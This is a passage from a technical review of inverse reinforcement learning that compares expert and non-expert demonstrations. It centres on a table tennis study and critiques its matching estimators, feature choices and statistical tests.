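The problem can remain even when a few beginners do get there. Viel and colleagues also write the estimator in a form that weights each recorded case by how often it serves as a neighbour. If the expert was in thirty positions with the opponent out wide, and the beginners were in just one, then with k = 1 that one beginner's stroke, including anything accidental about it, would count thirty times in Δ. Counting how often each non-expert state appears as a neighbour would reveal such cases.

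A simple remedy is to set a maximum distance and drop any expert state that has no neighbour within that distance. MMS has no such limit. A limit would make the remaining comparisons fairer but would also discard the positions that only the expert creates, which may be the most interesting part of the expert's strategy.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains another remedy, a correction developed by Abadie and Imbens. We fit a regression that predicts the non-experts' outcome from the state, then add to each neighbour's outcome the predicted difference in outcome between the expert's state and the neighbour's. In the example, a good regression would predict 0.4 with the opponent in the middle and 0.8 with the opponent out wide. Adding the difference of 0.4 to the neighbours' average gives 0.8, and the expert's lead shrinks to the correct 0.1. But the regression would have to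 predict the outcome with the opponent out wide without a single example, so the correction works well only when the mismatch is small.

Recording more non-experts would remove only some of the error in Δ. *Matching Estimators with Few Treated and Many Control Observations* (2019) studies the case of a few treated people and a growing number of untreated ones, which resembles a study with one expert and many beginners. The bias disappears as the untreated group grows, provided that the group covers the relevant states, but the estimate does not converge to the true effect because the random variation among the few treated people never averages out. Here, Δ would still include the random variation in the expert's 75 competitive rallies.

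### Differences that the state does not include

Two states can match on all thirteen variables and still differ in ways that matter to the players. For example, a ball with heavy spin calls for a different return from one with little spin at the same speed and angle. Muelling and colleagues reduced this problem by using rackets with surfaces chosen to prevent spin, but this meant they studied a simpler game.

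The opponent's intentions are harder to control. All the players faced the same opponent, but Muelling and colleagues suspect that he took more risks against weaker players. The non-expert data also include cooperative games, in which both sides tried to keep the rally going. A beginner and the expert could therefore be in the same measured state but receive quite different balls afterwards. With a horizon of two or more, MMS attributes the effect of those balls to the player. For example, if beginners get easier balls that they can attack more freely, their strokes will look better than they would have against the balls the expert received, and MMS will understate the expert's advantage.

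Muelling and colleagues note that including such information would require a partially observable MDP, a model in which the player acts on beliefs about things they cannot observe. We could also add more measured variables to the state. That would leave fewer hidden differences but make the neighbours more distant, which would increase the bias from poor matches.

### Credit for reaching a good position

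MMS compares players in the same state, which removes the effect of the state itself. This is desirable when players reach the state by luck, but experts reach good positions partly through skill, and the comparison removes that effect too.

In an invented exchange, the only feature is how far each stroke lands from the opponent. The expert's first stroke lands 0.4 away but pulls the opponent out of position, so the second can land in the open space, 0.9 away. Beginners starting from the same position also land their first stroke 0.4 away, but it leaves the opponent in the middle, so their second lands only 0.5 away. Occasionally, a beginner finds the opponent out of position by luck and also lands a stroke in the open space, 0.9 away.

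With H = 1, the difference is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 at the first stroke and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 at the second, so Δ is zero and MMS does not distinguish the expert from the beginners. With H = 2, the window that starts at the first stroke also includes the second. The expert averages 0.65 and the beginners average 0.45, so the expert gains 0.2 for setting up the shot.

The credit is therefore lost because the horizon is short. If the preparation takes four strokes and H is three, windows that start with the plan end before the benefit appears. A horizon covering the whole rally would include the entire effect in the comparison at the first stroke, but it would again assume that the opening state largely determines what follows. Muelling and colleagues tried horizons of one, two and three strokes.

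Suitable features can make up for some of the lost credit. If they include the angle at which the ball leaves the table, the expert's preparatory stroke differs from the beginners' even with H = 1. MMS would then put a weight on the angle itself, as if the expert valued the preparation for its own sake, when the expert may value it only for the shot that follows.

Poor matches can also restore some of the credit by accident. When no beginner reaches the expert's position and MMS uses a worse one instead, the expert gets credit for the better position as well as the stroke played there. In the earlier example with the opponent out wide, the better position accounted for 0.4 of the measured 0.5. The weights alone do not show how much of a difference comes from better strokes rather than better positions.

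### Estimating feature totals without matching

Other methods estimate what a player would collect from a state without searching for similar states. They use the fact that feature totals obey a recursion. The total from the present state equals the features of the present stroke plus the discounted total from the next state:

F(sₜ) = f(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[F(sₜ₊₁)]

This is the ordinary equation for a value, with a feature in place of the reward, so any method that estimates values can also estimate feature totals. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) assumes that each total is a weighted sum θ·φ(s) of chosen properties φ of the state. It then finds the θ for which the errors in the recursion are uncorrelated with those properties:

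Σ φ(sₜ) [ f(sₜ, aₜ) + γ θ·φ(sₜ₊₁) − θ·φ(sₜ) ] = 0

These equations are linear, so we can solve them directly from a fixed set of recordings. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) describes an earlier method that used LSTD both to evaluate policies and to estimate the expert's feature totals. Muelling and colleagues mention a study by Mori and colleagues that applied it to how people control the stiffness of their movements.

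LSTD can combine parts of different rallies. Suppose one beginner's rally passes from state A to state B, and nine other rallies also pass through B. The estimate for A can use what happened after B in all ten rallies, while a window that starts at A uses only the one. This makes longer horizons practical, and longer horizons capture more of the credit for reaching good positions. It also makes LSTD depend more on the Markov assumption. If the players in the nine other rallies faced a more cautious opponent, their results after B poorly predict what would have followed in the first rally.

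Choosing the properties φ is another difficulty. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) criticises LSTD for being highly sensitive both to these properties and to the distribution of the data. Using many properties does not easily solve the problem, since *Concentration bounds for temporal difference learning with linear function approximation* (2013) notes that solving the equations takes a prohibitive amount of computation as the number of properties grows. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* proposes a neural network that learns its own properties and uses them to predict the discounted feature totals, known as successor features. The network can also estimate these totals for policies other than the one that produced the recordings, which would allow Abbeel and Ng's loop to evaluate new rivals without a simulator.

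All of these estimators still need overlap between the positions that experts and beginners reach. In a position that no beginner has reached, MMS returns an average of strokes that beginners played elsewhere. LSTD and neural networks extrapolate from a fitted pattern, and can return totals that no player has produced from any position. With MMS, we can at least check whether the k neighbours behind an estimate resemble the expert's position.

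## Comparing whole games by their feature totals

Comparing whole games removes the need to find similar states, at the cost of mixing the players' choices with the balls they received.

Three methods compare feature totals for whole games or rallies, but each uses the non-experts' records differently. Maximum Margin for Game values (MMG) learns a reward that scores the expert above the weaker players. Relative entropy IRL uses the weaker players' rallies as a sample of ordinary play, and IRL from failure uses them as examples of behaviour to avoid.

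### Recorded players as rivals

Muelling and colleagues' MMG adapts Abbeel and Ng's loop by replacing the computed rivals with recorded players. It follows a version of the loop called the projection method, which needs only simple geometry. In Abbeel and Ng's tests on a 128-by-128 grid, this version converged slightly faster than the maximum-margin version.

A player's average totals over one game form a point with one coordinate for each feature. The algorithm looks for the mixture of non-expert points that lies closest to the expert's point. A mixture is like a team in which a random draw before each serve decides who plays the rally. If the draw picks player A 40% of the time and player C 60% of the time, the team's average totals are 0.4 times A's plus 0.6 times C's.

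In the earlier example with distance and height, the expert's totals were (3, 1), A's were (1, 1), B's were (3, 3) and C's were (4, 2). Starting from A, the first weights are (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). C has the highest value under these weights, so C becomes the next rival. On the line through A and C, the point nearest to the expert is (2.8, 1.6), which is the team just described. The new weights point from that team to the expert:

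w = F(expert) − F(nearest mixture) = (3, 1) − (2.8, 1.6) = (0.2, −0.6)

The expert's value is now 0, A and C both have −0.4, and B has −1.2. No player scores higher than the team, so further rounds change nothing. B's record has no effect on the result, because only the closest rivals determine the weights.

If a team of non-experts can reproduce the expert's totals exactly, the weights are zero. This happens with player D, whose totals were (5, 1), because an even split between A and D matches the expert. Abbeel and Ng would count this as a success, but it leaves MMG without a reward.

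Muelling and colleagues' algorithm listing nevertheless keeps the original stopping rule, which ends the loop when the distance between the expert and the mixture falls below a small ε. With A, B and C, the distance stays at about 0.63, so the loop would never end. A working version has to stop when the distance no longer shrinks.

The projection step can also fail with recorded players. Suppose the only non-experts are A and a player E with totals of (2, 1). The line through their points passes through the expert's point, so the projection is the expert's point and the weights are zero. Yet no team of A and E could match the expert, who places the ball farther from the opponent than either of them.

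The original method avoids this problem because each new rival is optimal under the current weights, so it scores at least as high as the expert. Recorded players usually score lower than the expert. Accepting only points between the two rivals fixes the problem, and here it gives E's point and weights of (1, 0). The listing does not show whether Muelling and colleagues did this.

The risk of fitting a wrong label by accident is large here. Seven players played three games each, so excluding the expert's competitive game leaves at most twenty games to mix, and the twenty features have nineteen independent dimensions. Real games do not differ from the expert's in random directions, but if they did, the chance that some mixture of them matched the expert would be only about one in 500,000.

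### Non-expert rallies as a background sample

MMG reduces each game to one average. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that uses the totals of individual rallies. It starts from a baseline distribution Q over trajectories and changes it as little as possible until its average feature totals match the expert's. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, measures the size of the change:

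minimise Σ P(τ) ln( P(τ) / Q(τ) )

subject to |Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − Fᵢ(expert)| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i

Here τ is a trajectory, fᵢ(τ) is its total for feature i, and P is the new distribution. The tolerance εᵢ allows for the limited number of expert demonstrations, and halves when that number quadruples. The expert need not be optimal, because the constraint concerns only the expert's totals. The solution is:

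P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the maximum-entropy model with a baseline added, and a uniform Q gives the maximum-entropy distribution again. To find the weights, we climb the following gradient until it reaches zero:

Fᵢ(expert) − Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − αᵢεᵢ

where αᵢ is 1 if the weight is positive or zero and −1 if it is negative. The last term pulls each weight towards zero, so small differences that could be due to chance get no weight.

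Suppose the only feature is whether a rally contains a wide shot. Half of the expert's rallies contain one, compared with a fifth of the baseline rallies. Ignoring ε, the gradient at w = 0 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the weight rises. When w reaches ln 4 ≈ 1.39, each rally with a wide shot counts four times as much as one without. Rallies with a wide shot then have the same total weight as those without (4 × 0.2 = 0.8), so the model's average matches the expert's 0.5 and the gradient is zero.

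The first step of this calculation subtracts average totals, but the baseline rallies are not negative examples. If half of them had contained a wide shot, the weight would have stayed at zero, however badly those players did. The objective does not require the baseline to be worse than the expert. If we added another expert's rallies to it, the method would find smaller differences.

Computing the model's average exactly would require the probability of every possible rally, including the opponent's responses. Boularias and colleagues instead estimate it by importance sampling. This technique takes samples from one distribution and reweights them to estimate an average under another. If the baseline policy plays a stroke 60% of the time and the recorded player plays it only 20% of the time, each recorded instance counts three times. For a whole rally, we multiply these ratios over all the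 strokes:

weight of τ ∝ (U(τ) / π(τ)) exp(w·f(τ))

U(τ) is the probability of the rally's actions under the baseline policy, and π(τ) is their probability under the policy that produced the recording. The probabilities of the opponent's responses are the same in both cases, so they cancel and we don't need a model of the opponent.

Muelling and colleagues chose a uniform Q because they wanted the most informative reward, rather than a policy to transfer to a robot. However, their algorithm does not divide by π(τ), which is unknown for a human player, so each non-expert rally starts with the same weight. The baseline is therefore in effect the pool of recorded rallies, not a uniform distribution over all possible ones. The resulting reward weights describe how the expert differs from this pool, and a player with twice as many recorded rallies has twice the influence on the baseline.

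The reweighting works only if the pool contains some rallies like the expert's. No reweighting can raise the average of a feature above its highest value in the pool. If the expert's average exceeds that value by more than ε, the feature's weight grows without limit. Even when the expert's average is lower, a few rallies can receive most of the total weight. A rally worth five units more than each of 99 others counts about 148 times as much as each of them, which gives it 60% of the total.

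Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racetrack, a 50-by-50 grid and the children's game of catching a ball in a cup. On the grid, ten expert demonstrations and ten trajectories of random actions were enough to learn a reward similar to the expert's. A maximum-entropy method that first had to learn a model of the grid did not recover the high reward at the goal. For the ball game, they used ten successful human attempts, and the learned reward produced a policy that succeeded every time after 1,000 sampled trajectories. The background samples on the racetrack and the grid came from random actions, so those tests do not show whether samples from human non-experts would work better.

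### Moving away from failures

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses weaker demonstrations as examples of what to avoid. This is difficult because a failed trajectory does not show which part of it was wrong. For example, a robot may reach its target but bump into someone on the way.

Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL, which allows for chance events. The learner must match the feature totals of the successes, while an extra term rewards it for differing from the failures:

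maximise H(π) + θ·z − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

subject to F(π) = F(successes) and F(π) − F(failures) = z

H(π) is the entropy of the learner's policy π, z is the gap between the learner's totals and those of the failures, and θ determines how much each part of the gap counts. The last term limits the size of θ. In each constraint, the learner starts from the same states as the demonstrations it is compared with.

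Each constraint contributes its own set of weights, and the reward uses their sum:

R = (w_D + w_F)·f

The weights w_D come from the successes. The algorithm adjusts them gradually, raising a feature's weight when the learner has less of that feature than the successes and lowering it when the learner has more. The weights w_F come from the failures and have a direct formula:

w_F = (F(π) − F(failures)) / λ

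If the learner collides less often than in the failed demonstrations, the weight on collisions is negative, which makes the next policy collide even less. The algorithm then recomputes the gap and repeats. Computing a new policy each round requires a model of the environment, so the method would be hard to apply to table tennis.

Suppose every successful trip reaches the target without a collision, and every failed trip reaches the target but has one collision. The totals for target and collisions are (1, 0) for the successes and (1, 1) for the failures. Once the learner behaves like the successes, w_F is:

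((1, 0) − (1, 1)) / λ = (0, −1/λ)

The failures therefore add a penalty for collisions but none for reaching the target. The two sets of weights don't cancel on the feature both kinds of trip share, because w_F depends on the difference between the learner and the failures, and matching the successes removes that difference for the shared feature.

This works less well early in training. A learner that reaches the target on only 20% of trips has a gap of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 on that feature, so w_F penalises reaching the target. Shiarlis and colleagues avoid most of this harm by starting with a large λ, which makes w_F small. They then lower λ by a constant factor each round until it reaches a chosen minimum. By the time the failures have much influence, the learner has learned a good deal from the successes. The gradual change also reduces oscillation, which occurs because w_F can jump from one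 round to the next while w_D moves in small steps.

If both kinds of demonstration start from the same states, matching the successes fixes the learner's feature totals and therefore the gap z. Only the entropy is left to maximise, so the exact solution is the same as without the failures. The failures can then affect only the path the algorithm takes to that solution and how quickly it gets there. They can change the solution itself only if they start from different states.

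### Tests with agents that wanted something else

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot that moves around a grid with a target and a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward for a successful agent and another for a failing agent, then used the best maximum-entropy policy for each reward to produce the demonstrations. The three tests differed in the agents' goals:

| Test | Successful agent's goals | Failing agent's goals |
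|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle |
| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle, reach the target |
| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle |

Over 20 runs of each test, the method scored higher on the successful agent's reward than ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, which used only the successes. In the contrasting test, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the new method assigned low rewards there. In the overlapping test, the new method still learned to reach the target, even though the failing agent also reached it. Gradually lowering λ made learning more stable in all three tests, but slower in two.

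In the complementary test, the failed demonstrations had the most to contribute because the successful agent was indifferent to the obstacle. The learner avoided the obstacle even better than the successful demonstrations did. This is useful but surprising, because a learner that exactly matched the successes' feature totals should come near the obstacle about as often as they did. The match was probably incomplete when training stopped after 60 rounds. Both kinds of demonstration also seem to have started from the same five states. If so, the exact solution would not have depended on the failures at all.

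In the contrasting test, Shiarlis and colleagues' method still performed better even when they increased the number of starting states for the successes from 5 to 50, 200 and 2,000 while keeping 5 for the failures.

The second task was a simulated factory with 512 states, in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts. The expert's largest weight was 0.4, for joining the parts. The failing agent had a weight of −2 for joining them and 1 for cleaning the first part. Over 15 runs, the method came close to the expert's score and again did better than ordinary IRL.

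The third test used 47 trajectories from an expert who drove a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another in the room. For safety, the 59 failed trajectories came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Nobody knew the true reward, so Shiarlis and colleagues applied ordinary IRL to each set of trajectories and treated the two inferred rewards as the true ones. They generated new demonstrations from those rewards and tested whether each method could recover the behaviour. Over six runs, the method with failures did substantially better on the "successful" reward and about the same on the "failed" one.

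This procedure guarantees that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that the demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model. Real drivers may not meet either condition. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a problem of realistic size, with 837,808 states and 1,401 features, but not that the inferred reward would make a robot more considerate.

In all these tests, the failing agents were good at pursuing the wrong goal. Most non-experts instead share the expert's goal but lack the skill to achieve it. A table tennis beginner may aim for the wide corner more often than the expert and miss the table. IRL from failure would then learn to avoid wide shots, even though the beginner chose a good shot and only executed it poorly.

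The failed grasps that Xie and colleagues recorded are closer to this case, since the volunteers were always trying to hold the object. Their method compares the demonstrator's action with the alternatives at each recorded state, rather than moving the learner's feature totals away from the failures. These comparisons give a set of inequalities on the reward weights. The method favours weights under which the learner's own choices produce inequalities similar to those from the successes and unlike those from the failures.

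Robotics researchers now also study which failures are worth recording. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) notes that some methods create failures by playing videos of successes backwards, which misses the plausible mistakes a robot makes. The paper compares sources of more realistic failures by what they cost to collect.

### Recent methods that use undesirable trajectories

A simple way to use failures is to give them negative labels. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict a positive number for each state in a successful attempt and a negative number for each state in a failed one. The numbers move from 0 at the start of an attempt to 1 or −1 at the end, because later states are more likely to have decided the outcome. The failures come from the learner's own attempts during training.

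Here, shared behaviour does cancel, because a state that appears equally often at the same step in successes and failures has an average label of zero. The time weighting limits the damage when successes and failures diverge towards the end. In the harder of two mazes with hidden dead ends, the method reached an average return of 201, compared with 114 for the best of six other methods. Training on both successes and failures also worked better than training on either alone.

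Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, return to the idea of moving towards one set of records and away from another. Their method, ContraDICE, works with the share of time d(s, a) that a policy spends on each combination of state and action:

minimise KL(d ‖ d_good) − α KL(d ‖ d_bad)

The number α determines how strongly the learner avoids the bad demonstrations. Subtracting a divergence can give a problem many separate local solutions, but here we can expand the objective:

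(1 − α) Σ d ln d − Σ d ln d_good + α Σ d ln d_bad

Only the first term is curved in d, and it curves upwards when α is below 1. The problem is then convex, so any local minimum is also global. At α = 1 only the linear terms remain, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward ln(d_good/d_bad). An action twice as common in the good data as in the bad then gets a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and one that is equally common gets zero. With a smaller α, the learner still imitates behaviour that both sets share.

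Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets of simulated walking, hand movements and kitchen tasks. In the walking tests, it had one expert trajectory, ten bad ones from random or partly trained agents, and a large unlabelled collection. These bad trajectories showed low skill, whereas those in the robot test showed deliberate collisions. ContraDICE averaged 94.1 over all the datasets, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert about 100. Without the bad trajectories it averaged 78.8, and adding them improved the result on every dataset.

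The benefit depends heavily on how a method uses the bad data. Two other methods that also received it averaged 19.5 and 9.2, less than several methods that did not receive it. ContraDICE also assumes that the labels are correct. Because its reward depends on how often each action appears in the records rather than on a short list of features, it is better suited to imitating an expert than to explaining what the expert values.

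A bad demonstration can achieve the main goal as skilfully as a good one but break safety rules, as when a driver arrives quickly by running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from a few trajectories known to be unsafe and a large unlabelled pool that achieves the same goal with varying degrees of safety. Since both groups do well at the main task, the difference between them mostly reflects safety. The method learns a cost function that assigns higher totals to the unsafe trajectories than to those in the pool, then imitates the pool while penalising actions with a high expected cost.

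On six simulated tasks, the resulting policies were about 2.8 times safer than those of the best competing method, with no loss of performance on the main goal. In one navigation task, Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe trajectories from 50 to 5. The results gradually worsened, because fewer trajectories cover fewer kinds of unsafe behavior, but the method outperformed its competitors at every size.

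## The table tennis study and its results

Muelling and colleagues ran MMS, MMG and relative entropy IRL on the same table tennis recordings. They asked whether the inferred rewards would separate the expert from players with other skill levels and styles, and which measurements matter most when a player chooses a stroke.

### The players and the games

Eight right-handed players took part. Five were naive players, who had never belonged to a table tennis club and had not trained regularly in the previous five years. The other three had played in a club for at least eight years, trained at least twice a week and competed regularly. One of these three was the opponent for everyone else.

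Each of the other seven played three games against him. In the first, both sides cooperated for ten minutes to make the rallies as long as possible. In the second, the participant tried to win while the opponent returned the ball "nicely". In the third, both tried to win. The second and third games ended when one side had won three sets.

Sixteen infrared cameras tracked the ball and the players' upper bodies 120 times a second. The experimenters coated the ball with reflective powder so the cameras could detect it. The powder added 2 grams, a large addition to a regulation ball's 2.7 grams, although Muelling and colleagues describe the effect on the ball as slight and gave everyone ten minutes to get used to it. The powder and the spin-free rackets both reduced spin, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups, since club players rely on spin and beginners struggle with it.

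Only one participant beat the opponent when both were trying to win, taking 41 of 75 rallies. Those 75 rallies became the expert demonstrations. The non-expert set contained all the games of the six players who lost, including the other skilled player, and all the cooperative games, including the expert's own.

"Expert" therefore means the player who won one game against one opponent. The expert won 41 of 75 rallies, and a player as good as the opponent would win at least that many about a quarter of the time. Skilled 1, the skilled player who lost, won 20 of 53. If he and the expert were equally good, a difference in win rates at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

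### What the reward could measure

Nine of the twenty features describe where on the table the ball lands. Two more measure how close it lands to the edges, and two measure its angle of travel at the bounce, one sideways and one vertical. One feature is for speed and another is for smashes, meaning balls faster than 10 metres per second. Four features involve the opponent. They are the ball's lengthwise and sideways distances from his racket hand, its closeness to his elbow, and whether it goes against the direction he is moving. The last feature is 1 for winning the rally, −1 for losing it and 0 before it ends.

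All three methods gave the largest weight to the feature for winning and losing. Muelling and colleagues left this feature out when they scored the players, because they wanted to know whether the strategic features alone were enough to distinguish the players. In MMS, leaving it out afterwards has the same effect as never including it, since each weight depends only on its own feature. In MMG and relative entropy IRL, the weights depend on one another, so the results of the rallies may still have influenced the remaining weights.

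The scaling of the features also affects the results. Most features range from 0 to 1, but the sideways angle and the opponent's movement range from −1 to 1. An MMS weight is proportional to the difference between the players on that feature, so the feature's contribution to the gap between their scores is proportional to the difference squared. Doubling a feature's range therefore quadruples its contribution. The sideways angle was one of the dominant features, perhaps partly because of its wider scale.

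### How far each player fell below the expert

To test the rewards on players who had not influenced them, Muelling and colleagues fitted each method seven times, each time leaving out 20 of the expert's competitive rallies and either all of one losing player's rallies or the expert's cooperative game. They compared the average reward per stroke in the expert's held-out rallies with the average in the held-out player's competitive game. The table gives the expert's lead in average reward, along with each player's points and the opponent's.

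| Held-out player | MMG | MMS | Relative entropy | Score, both competing | Score, opponent playing nicely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 13:33 | 5:33 |
| Naive 2 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 17:33 | 12:33 |
| Naive 3 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 10:33 | 2:33 |
| Naive 4 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 5:33 | 5:33 |
| Naive 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 17:33 | 2:33 |
| Skilled 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 20:33 | 21:34 |
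| Expert, cooperating | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | – | – |

The expert leads in every row under every method. But all the rows involve the same expert, so if he played unusually well in the held-out rallies, all the gaps would be too large. The test shows that the rewards carry over to new non-experts, but it can't show whether a second expert would also score above them.

Players who won more points generally had smaller gaps. The rank correlation between points in the competitive game and the gap is about −0.72 for MMS and −0.84 for both MMG and relative entropy IRL, where −1 would mean that the two orders are exact opposites. With only six players, a correlation at least as strong as the one for MMS would appear about 6% of the time if the gaps had nothing to do with skill. For the other two methods, the figure is about 2%.

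These correlations don't establish which method is best. Four of the five naive players won more points when the opponent was trying to win than when he was playing nicely, probably because he took more risks against them. Naive 5 went from 2 points to 17. If we measure skill by points in the competitive game, the correlation is −0.68 for MMS and only −0.44 for MMG and relative entropy IRL. The methods also differ on which player was worst. MMG and relative entropy IRL gave the largest gap to Naive 4, who did win the fewest points in the competitive game. MMS gave the largest gap to Naive 3, whom the opponent named as the weakest player.

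Naive 2 fits the pattern least well. Naive 2 and Naive 5 both won 17 points in the competitive game, but Naive 2's MMS gap is 0.07 and Naive 5's is 0.71. Skilled 1 won more points than either and has a gap of 0.33. In the thesis, Mülling concluded that Naive 2 chose strokes on the same principles as the expert and lost through inaccurate execution. The later article adds that the features may lack whatever distinguished Naive 2 from the expert. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the features describe where the ball went and not where the player meant to send it.

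In the cooperative game, the expert's skill is the same and only his aim changes, to keeping the rally going. His MMS gap in this game is 0.50, larger than those of Naive 2 and Skilled 1. The reward therefore can't be a simple measure of skill, since it ranks him below two weaker players.

### Looking one to three strokes ahead

Muelling and colleagues also varied the planning horizon H in MMS. The first three columns below give the expert's average lead over the whole game. The last two give the lead near the end of the rally.

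| Held-out player | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | Last stroke, H = 2 | Last two strokes, H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Naive 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Naive 3 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| Naive 4 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Naive 5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Skilled 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
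| Expert, cooperating | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Over the whole game, a reward fitted to single strokes separates the players about as well as one fitted to three strokes in a row, so these columns give no evidence that planning ahead matters.

Near the end of the rally, the lead grows when H rises from 2 to 3, which Muelling and colleagues attribute to the longer horizon. But the columns also differ in the strokes they cover, since the H = 2 column includes only the last stroke and the H = 3 column averages the last two. The gaps for the whole game hardly change between H = 2 and H = 3, so the weights are probably similar, and most of the increase must come from including the second-to-last stroke.

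We can estimate the expert's lead on the second-to-last stroke if we assume the weights are the same. Skilled 1 is 0.12 ahead of the expert on the last stroke but 0.24 behind on the average of the last two, so he must be about 0.60 behind on the second-to-last. Naive 2 is 0.21 ahead on the last stroke and, by the same calculation, about 0.29 behind on the one before. The expert's advantage over these two players seems to come from the second-to-last stroke, which sets up the final one.

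### The strategy behind the weights

MMS and relative entropy IRL gave the largest weights to the two bounce angles, the regions of the table and the sideways distance from the opponent. Both rewards favour balls played diagonally to the opponent's backhand side and balls that land far to one side of his racket. They penalise balls close to his elbow. Speed has a small positive weight and hardly separates the players.

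MMS and relative entropy IRL differ on some of the smaller weights. MMS gives a slightly positive weight to landing the ball near the end of the table, while relative entropy IRL gives it a fairly large negative one. They also give opposite signs to the lengthwise distance from the opponent. Mülling and colleagues report that the reward from MMS distinguished the expert from the others on 91% of the dominant features, compared with 83% for relative entropy IRL and 71% for MMG. Because MMG did worst on this measure, they did not analyse its individual weights in the same detail.

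The weights reward a wide ball and a distant ball on every stroke, so they don't show a sequence alone. Muelling and colleagues found the sequence by calculating each feature's contribution separately for the last few strokes. Under MMS, the sideways distance from the opponent contributes only about 0.05 to the expert's lead when averaged over all strokes, but about 0.26 on the last stroke. The sideways angle contributes most on the second-to-last stroke, about 0.48.

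The results therefore suggest that the expert used a two-stroke plan. He played the ball very wide to the backhand, which drew the opponent to that side, and then played the next ball away from him. The second ball usually didn't go as far as the forehand area, because the opponent had moved so far across that the middle of the table was already some distance from him. Naive 2 and Skilled 1 also played to the backhand, but less wide near the end of the rally, and they didn't follow up by playing the other way.

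This plan agrees with the estimates for the second-to-last stroke and makes sense as table tennis. However, the calculation combines rallies that the player won with rallies that he lost. It shows that the expert ended rallies differently from the others, but not that the plan won him points. Comparing the rallies he won with those he lost would test this more directly.

The plan may also have suited this particular opponent. If his backhand was weak, any successful player would have aimed there, and the same reward could lead to poor shots against someone with a strong backhand.

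### Which differences are statistically reliable

For each feature, Muelling and colleagues ran a paired t-test on the average rewards of the expert and the non-experts. They tested ten features or groups of features under MMS and relative entropy IRL, which makes twenty tests in all. Nine gave p-values below 0.05:

| Feature | p, MMS | p, relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of the table | 0.008 | 0.03 |
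| Sideways angle | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Against the opponent's movement | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Sideways distance from the opponent | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Closeness to the elbow | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The article reports all of these tests with four degrees of freedom, which would mean five pairs of players, but the printed p-values match five degrees of freedom and therefore six pairs. Six non-experts lost to the opponent, so the printed "4" is probably a mistake. The difference moves a result across the 0.05 threshold only for the sideways distance from the opponent, on which the second half of the plan depends. For that distance, recomputing from the printed t-values gives p-values of 0.044 for MMS and 0.043 for relative entropy IRL with five degrees of freedom, but 0.056 and 0.055 with four.

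A larger problem is the number of tests. With twenty tests, we would expect one p-value below 0.05 even if none of the features differed between the players. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025. None of the results meets this threshold.

That correction is too strict here because the tests overlap heavily. Both methods use the same rallies, and a ball played wide to the backhand changes both the sideways angle and the region of the table. Nine low p-values are also many more than the one expected by chance, though the overlap means they are not nine separate findings. The evidence that the expert played differently from the others is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular feature.

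The t-tests also ignore the variation in the expert's own play. Every pair contains the same expert, so an unusual run in his held-out rallies would look like a real difference. We would need several experts to find out whether experts in general play this way. Muelling and colleagues considered having each player repeat the game several times, but expected the players to change their behaviour as they got to know the opponent.

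They conclude that three elements are key: playing diagonally to the backhand, keeping the ball far from the opponent and playing it flat. The t-tests do not support the third, with p-values of 0.26 and 0.73 for flatness. Playing against the opponent's movement had the lowest p-values but is not among the three because it contributed little to the gap. The p-values also depend on how much the players vary, so a small but consistent difference can be statistically reliable and a feature with a large weight can be unreliable.

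### Learning to play from an inferred reward

Neither the article nor the thesis reports a policy trained on the inferred reward, so we don't know whether a machine that optimised it would play well. Mülling's thesis describes a robot arm that learned to return balls to a human partner. After an hour of play, its success rate rose from 74% to 88%, and it could return up to nine balls in a row. But it learned from demonstrated arm movements and the results of its own strokes, not from the inferred reward. Mülling left combining this learning with the inferred reward for later work, and noted that the robot would first need a movable base to carry out different strategies.

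A later experiment did train a table tennis robot on inferred rewards. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) used three demonstrations each of a push, a slice and a topspin stroke. It inferred one reward for the shared task and a separate one for each type of stroke. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot struck 83% of the balls it received.

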